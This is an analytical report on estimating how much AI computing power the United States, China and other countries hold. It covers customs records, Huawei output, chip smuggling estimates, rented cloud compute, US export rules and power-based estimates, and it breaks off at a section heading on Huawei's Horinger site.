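Chips often enter a country inside other products. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) finds that domestic factories and recorded chip imports account for only about half of American chip consumption, which is about a quarter of the world total. Much of the rest arrives inside computers, phones and other goods. An analyst who looked only at the product codes for chips would miss most AI servers.

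Assembly in third countries complicates the count further. The Taiwanese company Wiwynn has a server factory in Johor, Malaysia, and the American company Super Micro can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month there, according to TrendForce (2025). Suppose Taiwan ships 100 chips to Malaysia, where a factory builds them into servers and sends 90 on to the United States. Counting by first destination would credit Malaysia with all 100. Adding both countries' gross imports would give 190. Subtracting re-exports gives the correct count, 10 for Malaysia and 90 for the United States, if the records show how many chips left inside the servers.

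Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. It is impossible to tell from trade records alone whether those machines stayed in Malaysian data centres. The same problem is larger for Hong Kong, which led the world in processor imports in 2023 but is largely a re-export hub, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*. Customs statistics treat Hong Kong separately from mainland China, so chips that move between them count as trade.

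These counts assume that shippers declare their goods honestly. In October 2026 Malaysian authorities intercepted servers with AI chips worth $12.2 million on their way from one Asian country to another. The shippers had declared them as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report. If the shipment had passed, a search of the records for computers would have missed it.

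The customs figures also depend on the period they cover. According to 何, the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. Because the stock is growing fast, new chips make up a large part of it, and that half-year alone raised the cumulative share noticeably. If the cumulative figure of 72% runs to mid-2026, the American share of the stock at the end of 2025 must have been about two thirds.

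### Number of chips and computing power

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, according to 何. The article misidentifies Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so its 18% is somewhat less reliable than the 10%, which Epoch AI has published itself. The two figures imply that the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

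A difference of that size is plausible. Huawei's Ascend 910B is rated at about 0.35 H100-equivalents and the newer 910C at about 0.77 (You et al.), while Nvidia's B200 comes to about 2.5 on the smuggling study's figures. It therefore takes about seven 910Bs to match one B200. The export controls also pushed Chinese buyers towards weaker Nvidia chips such as the H20.

If a treaty set duties by the number of chips, China's duties would be almost twice as large as under a measure of computing power. China would have good reason to prefer computing power, and could argue that counting chips penalises a country for using slow ones. The United States could reply that inspectors can count chips more easily than they can establish how fast an unfamiliar Chinese processor runs. A unit that took memory into account would give different shares from either measure.

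### China's domestic production

Domestic production and smuggling are especially uncertain parts of China's total. You and colleagues estimate that Huawei produced 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 (90% interval 130,000–240,000) and 530,000 in 2025 (450,000–620,000).

These figures draw on the work of outside analysts, who disagree about 2025. The table converts three of the published counts using Epoch AI's ratios. It treats all the chips in the Commerce Department's count as 910Cs, which gives the highest possible total for that count.

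| Source of the 2025 count | 910B chips | 910C chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm | 152,000 | 653,000 | 560,000 |
| Bernstein, a broker | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in total | | 150,000 at most |

Two of the three counts fall below Epoch AI's 90% interval. Epoch AI gave more weight to the SemiAnalysis figure because the analysis behind it was far more detailed. It suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China. The interval is narrow because Epoch AI largely took the SemiAnalysis figure as given, so an arms control negotiator would be wise to use a wider one.

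Estimates of domestic production, including the Commerce Department's low figure, depend on which chips count as domestic. Huawei's Ascend chips need a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the die. Huawei obtained dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from abroad until the United States tightened its export controls. Adding domestic production to imports can therefore count a Taiwanese die twice, once when it enters China and again when Huawei sells the finished chip.

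The supply of dies or memory, whichever is scarcer, also limits how many chips Huawei can complete. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. That would not necessarily mean Huawei was making fewer chips, because the figure also depends on Nvidia's growth. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

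Huawei is the only Chinese chip designer in the sales dataset described by You et al. Counting chips from smaller companies such as Cambricon would raise China's total.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there. Epoch AI published a model in April 2026 that gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

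Epoch AI reasoned that a smuggled chip must leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China. Analysts can therefore estimate the number of smuggled chips from either diversion or resale, and the two estimates should roughly agree. Evidence of diversion comes from indictments and press investigations of sellers and middlemen outside China. Evidence of resale comes mostly from reporters who contacted vendors in China, where selling the chips is legal.

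Known allegations of diversion add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of that computing power. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of Super Micro of diverting Nvidia chips worth $2.5 billion through a front company. In the other, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has shown that they did. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reported on 2 December that the US government has since put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it.

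Epoch AI reduced these totals to allow for false or exaggerated claims and then scaled them up for smuggling that nobody had detected:

smuggled compute = alleged diversion × share that really reached China ÷ share of diversion that comes to light.

The model uses an assumed range of 50% to 100% for the share of the Super Micro shipments that reached China, and 0% to 100% for the share of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also applies a general discount for reporting errors, based on a median accuracy of 80%. With the midpoints of the two ranges and the general discount applied to everything, the total is about 150,000 H100-equivalents.

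The estimate depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25%, partly by analogy with the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Dividing 150,000 by 0.25 gives 600,000, close to the median of 530,000 from the full simulation. A detection rate of 10% would give 1.5 million, and 80% would give about 190,000. The study gives the upper end of its range as 80% in the main text but 60% in a footnote. The evidence cannot settle the rate, because undetected cases leave no record.

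The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 vendors. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors and spoken to 25 of them, and the New York Times had found nearly 100 shops and spoken to 11. Sales per vendor are much less certain, with a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The estimate then adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling, on the assumption that about 82% of the chips pass through the visible market.

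This side gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The diversion side gave a median of 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined the two by averaging simulated values from each, giving more weight to the diversion side because the indictments contain specific quantities.

Averaging the two estimates also narrows the combined interval, because a high value from one is often averaged with a low value from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent, which is doubtful. Several cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the servers that reporters saw on sale may have come from the Super Micro scheme. The published interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

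For comparison, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper by Grunewald and Fist for the Washington think tank CNAS, gives an earlier estimate for 2024. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to 2025. The table shows medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The yearly medians do not add up exactly to the median for the whole period.

| Smuggled into China | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
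|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
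| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

For the two years combined, Epoch AI's median is 23% higher in chips but 47% higher in computing power, because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers carried newer models. About half of the chips in its 2025 estimate belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from the same source.

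Chips and H100-equivalents are easy to confuse. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips. This fits Epoch AI's figure of 466,000 chips, but the number is also close to ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents, which corresponds to far fewer chips.

SemiAnalysis has more recently used a third unit, electric power. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, and at that rate 1.5 gigawatts would power a million H100s. That number is above Epoch AI's median but within its interval, and it may include chips smuggled in 2026.

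### The mismatch between Malaysian and Chinese records

Trade statistics offer a separate check on smuggling, because the customs authorities of both countries should record the same shipment. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

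Ordinary recording practices could explain part of the $3.2 billion gap. Statistics offices usually record imports by country of origin but exports by last known destination. A Malaysian-built server that travelled through Singapore could therefore appear in China's data as an import from Malaysia, and in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore. Freight and insurance also make import values slightly higher, but not enough to explain a sixfold difference. An exporter who wanted to evade the controls would also have a motive to hide the destination from Malaysian officials.

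If the whole gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. That is roughly 30% of Epoch AI's median for all routes. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte has since traced one such case, in which Nvidia servers discovered in Shanghai had gone to Malaysia in late 2025, according to HWSW's Hungarian news report *Jelent a Gigabyte*. Gigabyte did not name the original buyer and could not explain how the servers reached China.

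The mismatch also affects the customs method. China's import records include at least some servers that Malaysia's export records omit, so an analyst would count those servers in Malaysia's total if relying on exporters' records, but in China's if using China's records.

### Comparing the published shares

An estimate assembled from Epoch AI's figures puts China's stock at the end of 2025 at 1.86 million H100-equivalents, or about 8% of a world stock of 22 million. China bought legally or made about 1.2 million of these, including some 710,000 that Huawei supplied in 2024 and 2025. The rest is the median estimate for smuggled chips. Varying only the smuggling estimate across its interval moves China's share between 7% and 13%.

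Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, at least in rated speed, mainly because official Nvidia exports to China had paused. But by these figures, the two companies supplied China with roughly equal amounts of compute in 2025 if smuggled chips are counted.

| Method | Date | Unit | Coverage | United States | China |
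|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster census, Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | Peak speed | Known large clusters, 10–20% of world capacity | 75% | 15% |
| Company ownership, Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Peak speed | Chips of five American companies, wherever they stand | At least 71% | Not covered |
| Sales, Huawei output and smuggling, calculated from Epoch AI's figures | End of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Chips in China, including smuggled ones | Not covered | 8% (7–13%) |
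| Customs and domestic production, Epoch AI | Since 2022 | Computing power | Cumulative acquisitions | 72% | About 10% |
| The same, 何 | Since 2022 | Number of chips | Cumulative acquisitions | Not given | About 18% |
| The same, 何 | First half of 2026 | Computing power | New acquisitions only | 78% | Not given |

The census gives China a larger share of computing power than any other method, partly because it has an earlier date. During 2025 China gained roughly 530,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei, 480,000 from smugglers and a smaller amount from legal H20 imports. Subtracting these from its stock at the end of 2025 leaves about 800,000 at the end of 2024. If the world's stock grew 3.3-fold in 2025, it was about 6.7 million at the start of the year, and China had about 12% of it. China's stock more than doubled that year, but the rest of the world's grew faster, so China's share fell. The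 remaining difference may come from uneven coverage, for instance because many of Google's chips are missing from the list.

The two American figures, 71% and 72%, are close only by coincidence. The 71% figure counts chips owned by the five companies, including those they keep abroad, and leaves out chips with any other American owner. The 72% figure covers all chips located in the United States, so it would include a foreign company's chips in Texas.

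The customs and sales estimates for China, 10% and 8%, are closer than expected given their uncertainties. But they cover different periods, and both depend on estimates of China's domestic production, so an error in estimating Huawei's output would make both too high or both too low.

Rhodium Group, a research firm, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In its scenarios, the American lead in 2027 would be about 7 to 1 if Washington lets Chinese firms rent chips from American cloud companies, and 12 to 1 with strict enforcement against smuggling and renting. The customs figures also give a ratio of about 7 to 1, but their total for China includes only chips on Chinese territory.

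## Assigning rented cloud compute to a country

A chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and rented by a customer from a third. This is common in cloud computing, because cloud companies own large numbers of chips and rent them out over the internet. An agreement that divided duties among countries according to their compute would need a rule for assigning these chips. The rule could count them towards the country where they are located (hosted compute), the home country of their owner (owned compute) or the home country of the customer (used compute).

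### One data centre and three countries

Oracle, an American cloud company, rents out chips in Malaysia to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) wrote in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* that this relationship started the rise of the Malaysian state of Johor as the world's second-largest AI hub. Suppose Oracle owns 100,000 H100-equivalents there and ByteDance rents them all. They would count as hosted compute for Malaysia, owned compute for the United States and used compute for China.

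There are often more than three parties. The company that owns the chips may not own the building, for example. Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) reported that Oracle planned to lease data centres on the Indonesian island of Batam from the Singaporean operator DayOne and be the only tenant. A rule that assigns compute by ownership therefore has to specify that it means ownership of the chips. Even then, the owner may be unknown. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* lists no owner for the chips at a DayOne site in Johor, which it estimates at 584,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly a third of China's total at the end of 2025.

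The customer can be just as hard to identify. ByteDance gained access to more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway through Spring, its Singapore subsidiary, which rented them from the British company Nscale. Spring brought in 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Yet Nscale's filings for an American stock market listing did not mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). An analyst who went by the name on the contract would assign this compute to Singapore, so assigning it to China requires tracing the customer to its ultimate parent company.

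Sometimes one company owns the data centre, another runs the chips, and a third uses them. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026).

| Arrangement | Hosted | Owned | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
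| Oracle's chips in Johor, rented by ByteDance | Malaysia | United States | China |
| Chips at Nscale's site in Norway, rented by ByteDance's subsidiary | Norway | United Kingdom, if Nscale owns the chips | China by parent company, Singapore by contract |
| Chips in YTL's building in Johor, run by Speedmatrix for Alibaba | Malaysia | Unclear | China |

Customers can also sublet the compute they rent. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would provide the Chinese company Tencent with about 100,000 AI chips in Southeast Asia under a five-year, $7 billion deal. Neither company has confirmed the deal. According to Patrizio (2026), in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*, Tencent's executives have said that new capacity will go first to training and then to inference, and that Tencent Cloud could offer any surplus to its customers. If a Brazilian company rented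 some of that surplus, China would be using less compute and Brazil more, though perhaps only Tencent would know.

### How far the rules diverge

In *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Pilz and Khan (2026) compare two of the rules. They project that the United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China if compute is assigned by location, but 8.1 times as much if it is assigned by user. Chinese users would get about a third of their compute from chips they rent abroad.

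These figures also imply that American users rely on chips abroad. If China hosts 100 units of compute and that is two thirds of what its companies use, they use 150. The United States then hosts about 1,100 units, while American users have 8.1 × 150, or about 1,215. Counting compute by user instead of location therefore raises China's figure by about 50% and the American figure by about 10%.

Rhodium Group's ratios count American compute by where it is located and Chinese compute by who uses it. With Pilz and Khan's figures, this method would give 1,100 to 150, or about 7.3 to 1. It makes the American lead look smaller than counting both countries by location or both by user.

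The choice of rule would matter to a treaty that divided costs in proportion to compute. If the United States and China split a cost this way, China would pay about 8% of it if compute were assigned by location and 11% if it were assigned by user. China's bill would be nearly a third higher under the second rule, for the same set of chips.

Counting compute by owner widens the American lead over China. According to Epoch AI, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or about 1.2 million of some 22 million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips. The American lead by ownership was therefore at least 13 to 1. Including the median estimate for smuggled chips would lower the ratio to between 8 and 9 to 1.

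King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. This is a percentage of US-owned compute, while the similar figure of just over 5% is a percentage of the world's compute.

The choice of rule can determine whether a smaller country appears in the figures at all. Malaysia hosts a great deal of compute, but foreign customers use much of it and foreign companies own at least some of it. A country with a large cloud company but little cheap electricity could be in the opposite position, with a high figure if compute is assigned by headquarters and a low one if it is assigned by territory.

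### Estimating how much China rents

Nobody outside the industry knows how much foreign compute Chinese companies rent. A rental leaves no public record comparable to a chip designer's accounts or a customs entry. King knows of no cloud provider that publishes its rentals to Chinese customers or reports them to the US government. She therefore estimated upper and lower bounds on the amount rented.

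For the upper bound, King worked out how much compute was available for anyone to rent. Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s from 2022 to the end of 2025, according to data from Epoch AI. King then narrowed this down in three steps:

1. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which left about 16 million.
2. She subtracted the compute that cloud companies had set aside for the leading American AI developers, which left about 11 million. For this step she included data centres that had opened as late as May 2026, because new chips take at least three to six months to test and put into service.
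3. She sorted through the remaining buyers of Nvidia chips, whom Epoch AI groups together as "Other", and arrived at about 9 million.

The 9 million figure is an upper bound that assumes only Chinese customers rented chips. The number they actually rented must be far lower, because banks, universities and software companies around the world also rent AI chips. The bound is still useful because it shows that a shortage of rentable chips would not have held Chinese companies back.

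The lower bound, 670,000 H100-equivalents, comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true amount is probably close to this, if the reports are accurate. She also cites a simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk that gives about 1 million. Both estimates may share a weakness because they depend on public information, and the Nscale case shows how easily a large customer can stay hidden.

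ByteDance planned to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). Noah Tan's Carnegie Endowment article *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) describes two more deals. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, and the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 chips of the same generation in Indonesia. With the chips in Norway, these deals come to about 55,000 chips, or 138,000 H100-equivalents. That is a fifth of King's lower bound, so most of the bound must come from other rentals. The reported Oracle deal with Tencent came after her estimate and could alone add between 100,000 and 250,000 H100-equivalents, depending on whether the chips are closer to the H100 or the B200.

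China's share of the world's compute stock at the end of 2025 depends on which of King's estimates of rented compute is added to it. The 1.86 million H100-equivalents in China were 8% of the world total. Adding 670,000 rented H100-equivalents raises the share to between 11% and 12%, adding a million raises it to 13%, and adding the upper bound of 9 million raises it to 49%. A share of 49% is not credible, but nobody can rule it out from published rental data alone.

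The percentage that renting adds to China's compute also depends on whether China's own stock is counted with smuggled chips. According to King, even a modest amount of renting could be adding more than 60%. Her figure of 670,000 yields that percentage only if China's own stock is about 1.1 million, which is roughly the stock without smuggled chips. With smuggled chips included, the same figure adds 36%.

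King's lower bound is easy to confuse with two other numbers that describe China's compute.

| Figure | What it counts | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| 670,000 | Chips that Chinese companies rent, lower bound (King) | H100-equivalents |
| 660,000 | Chips that smugglers brought into China through 2025, median (Epoch AI) | H100-equivalents |
| 653,000 | Ascend 910C chips that Huawei made in 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | Chips, worth about 500,000 H100-equivalents |

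The first two figures are close by coincidence. Rented chips stay abroad and smuggled chips end up in China, so an analyst can normally add the two figures. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with 50,000 missing chips, is hard to classify. Its chips count as rented if Chinese customers used them in Southeast Asia, and as smuggled if someone took them to China. An analyst who relied on separate press reports could count the same chips twice.

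### Arguments for each rule

The best argument for assigning compute to the host country is physical control. The host government can send inspectors into a data centre or cut off its power. Malaysia showed some of this authority in November 2026, when it advised its data centres not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). Hosts also profit. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026).

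However, Malaysia does not decide what ByteDance trains and could reasonably object to taking on duties for that training. Counting compute toward the host country would also let a country lower its figure by renting compute abroad instead of building it at home. If the host had not joined the treaty, the treaty's figures would omit that compute.

Owners control day-to-day access to their chips. Oracle can refuse a customer, limit how many chips it rents or close its account. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy, but Noah Tan writes that they have the technical ability to do so. Ownership is also concentrated, so a government could obtain records for most of the world's chips from a few companies. But counting chips by owner would make the United States responsible for models that Chinese developers train on American-owned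 chips. A cloud company could also change the national figures by selling its chips to a firm in another country and leasing them back, even if its customers kept running the same programs.

Assigning compute to the user's country follows the risk most closely, at least for training, because the developer chooses the data, the model size and the safety tests wherever the chips are. According to Noah Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. A measure of hosted compute would assign those chips to Malaysia and its neighbours rather than to China.

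For inference, it is less clear who the user is. American data centres also run Chinese AI models (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). If a company in Ohio rents chips in Virginia from an American cloud company to run a model that Alibaba published, all three rules would assign the compute to the United States, even though a Chinese developer decided how the model behaves. When a developer rents chips to offer its own model to the public, the developer is the cloud company's customer, but millions of people in other countries may be using the chips through the model.

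A treaty could assign compute to countries by a different rule for each duty, so that each state is responsible for what it can control. Malaysia could admit inspectors to the Johor data centre, the United States could require Oracle to keep records of its customers, and China could answer for what ByteDance trains there. This would not work for a duty that the parties have to divide, such as paying for an inspectorate. Applying all three rules would count the same chips three times, so the parties would still have to choose one rule or agree on weights.

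### American rules on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the US export control rule that the Commerce Department put into force on 19 November, uses all three ways of assigning compute, by host, owner and user. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies with an American ultimate parent if the exporter meets certain reporting duties. It also requires a licence for chips anywhere in the world that will go into data centres providing a significant amount of compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent.

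The threshold for a significant amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would exceed it several times over. The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that work together as one network, so a provider cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several linked sites. But a customer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers might stay below the threshold with every one of them.

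The licence requirement for Chinese customers does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which posts or products people see. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a threat to national security. A treaty on AI risk might include a similar exemption, but someone would have to determine what each customer used its chips for. ByteDance, for example, runs recommender systems and also trains advanced models, so its measured compute could vary considerably depending on how much was attributed to each.

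The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would treat remote access to chips as an export. This would give the Commerce Department authority over rentals of chips inside the United States, where it has few powers now because a sale to an American data centre is not an export. An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The revised bill has also passed the House, but it had not become law when Noah Tan described it in May 2026. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

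If the Commerce Department used the new authority, cloud providers would have to verify who their buyers and end users were. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for such checks because estimates of China's compute vary so widely. Verified names and parent companies, along with the number of chips and hours each customer rented, would replace most of King's range with a count. Identity checks would not show whether a customer was training a model or running one, so providers would have to examine the work itself to find out.

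Determined customers could still evade the checks by using shell companies, disguising their location or dividing a large training run among several clusters. The providers' own staff would do most of the checking, and providers lose money when they turn a customer away. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which would supervise them, already struggles to enforce its hardware controls, according to US Government Accountability Office assessments cited by Noah Tan.

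The November rule will probably change how much compute Chinese companies rent before anyone has measured it properly. Data centres that already provided them with significant compute have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face export restrictions. Malaysia has told its data centres to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Some rentals will probably end, which would bring the figures for hosted and used compute closer together. Others may continue under less recognisable names, in which case estimates based on press reports would overstate the fall.

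## Estimating compute from electricity use

Companies can keep a rental contract secret, but the chips still need electricity, and the site must remove the heat they produce. Analysts can therefore estimate a site's or a company's compute from its power capacity, measured in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). A 1 GW site draws about as much electricity as a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

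### From megawatts to chips

The conversion has three steps:

1. IT power = site power ÷ power usage effectiveness
2. number of chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × IT overhead)
3. H100-equivalents = number of chips × speed of each chip relative to an H100

A data center's IT power is the power its computing equipment draws. Most of the other power it uses goes to cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the data center's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default peak-load PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Yearly averages can be lower because cooling systems work hardest on hot days. Google's average PUE was 1.09 in 2025.

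Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the ordinary processors, memory and network parts in its server. It is about 1,275 watts for an H100 and 1,833 watts for a B200 in one of Nvidia's GB200 servers. IT overhead is a multiplier that accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI normally sets it at 1.14, with a plausible range of 1.00 to 1.35. At 1.14, an H100 accounts for about 1,450 watts of IT power and a B200 for about 2,090.

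A 100 MW site with a PUE of 1.3 has 77 MW of IT power, enough to run about 53,000 H100s or 37,000 B200s. The B200s would together be as fast as 93,000 H100s.

### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, so chip companies' accounts do not show how many it uses. But it has disclosed the capacity of the data centres it rents: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

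Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how its analysts converted these figures. They assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia had sold a few months earlier. By the end of 2025 this gives about 1.48 Hopper chips, such as the H100, for every newer Blackwell chip, such as the B200. Together, 1.48 Hoppers and one Blackwell need about 4,240 watts and have the speed of 4.01 H100s, which comes to 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Hence

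1,900 MW × 945 ≈ 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. This estimate is slightly lower mainly because the model includes some older chips. Part of the uncertainty arises because OpenAI did not specify whether the 1.9 GW it disclosed meant IT power or the power of whole sites. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability to IT power. If the figure instead covers whole sites, dividing by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7 would lower the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.6 million.

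The analysts also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing ($16.3 billion in 2025) and the hourly price of renting chips. This gave 1.64 million for the end of 2025, close to the power estimate. The two methods differed more for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

The assumed mix of chips can change the estimate more than any of these adjustments. The table shows what 1.9 GW of IT power would supply if every chip were the same kind. Nvidia's A100 is the predecessor to its H100. The Ascend figures are averages for Huawei's Horinger site.

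| Chip | IT power per chip | Speed relative to an H100 | H100-equivalents per MW | H100-equivalents from 1.9 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 930 W | 0.32 | 340 | 0.65 million |
| Huawei Ascend, mostly 910C | 1,500 W | 0.72 | 480 | 0.9 million |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,450 W | 1 | 690 | 1.3 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 870 W | 0.66 | 750 | 1.4 million |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 | 2.3 million |

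The same uncertainty affects the 1.5 GW of smuggled Nvidia chips that SemiAnalysis reported. Read as IT power, that figure would equal 1.8 million H100-equivalents, rather than a million, if the chips were all B200s.

### Estimating a site's power from images and permits

Few operators disclose a site's power, so analysts estimate it from the equipment outside the buildings. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and a modern AI data centre produces so much that its cooling units usually stand on the roof or beside the walls, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its fans. The calculation is then

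IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit implied a nearly identical figure.

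Most sites lack such a good check. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare against, the cooling model's estimate was 77% to 118% of it, but the analysts had tuned the model on some of the same data. They think 80% of their estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

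Other equipment helps to catch such mistakes. A site on the grid needs a substation, and the substation's size indicates how much power the site can take, though in China substations are often hidden inside buildings. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the permit lists their number and capacity. Operators often install enough backup for the whole site, but this is becoming less common at the largest sites. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources for the power of each building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

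Analysts follow construction with free, low-resolution images that show cleared land and new roofs. They buy images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better to count cooling fans. A finished building may still be empty, so they also look for signs that the cooling is running.

Adding up the compute at known sites does not yet give a national total. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database misses many sites below 100 MW, and Epoch's cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

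### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

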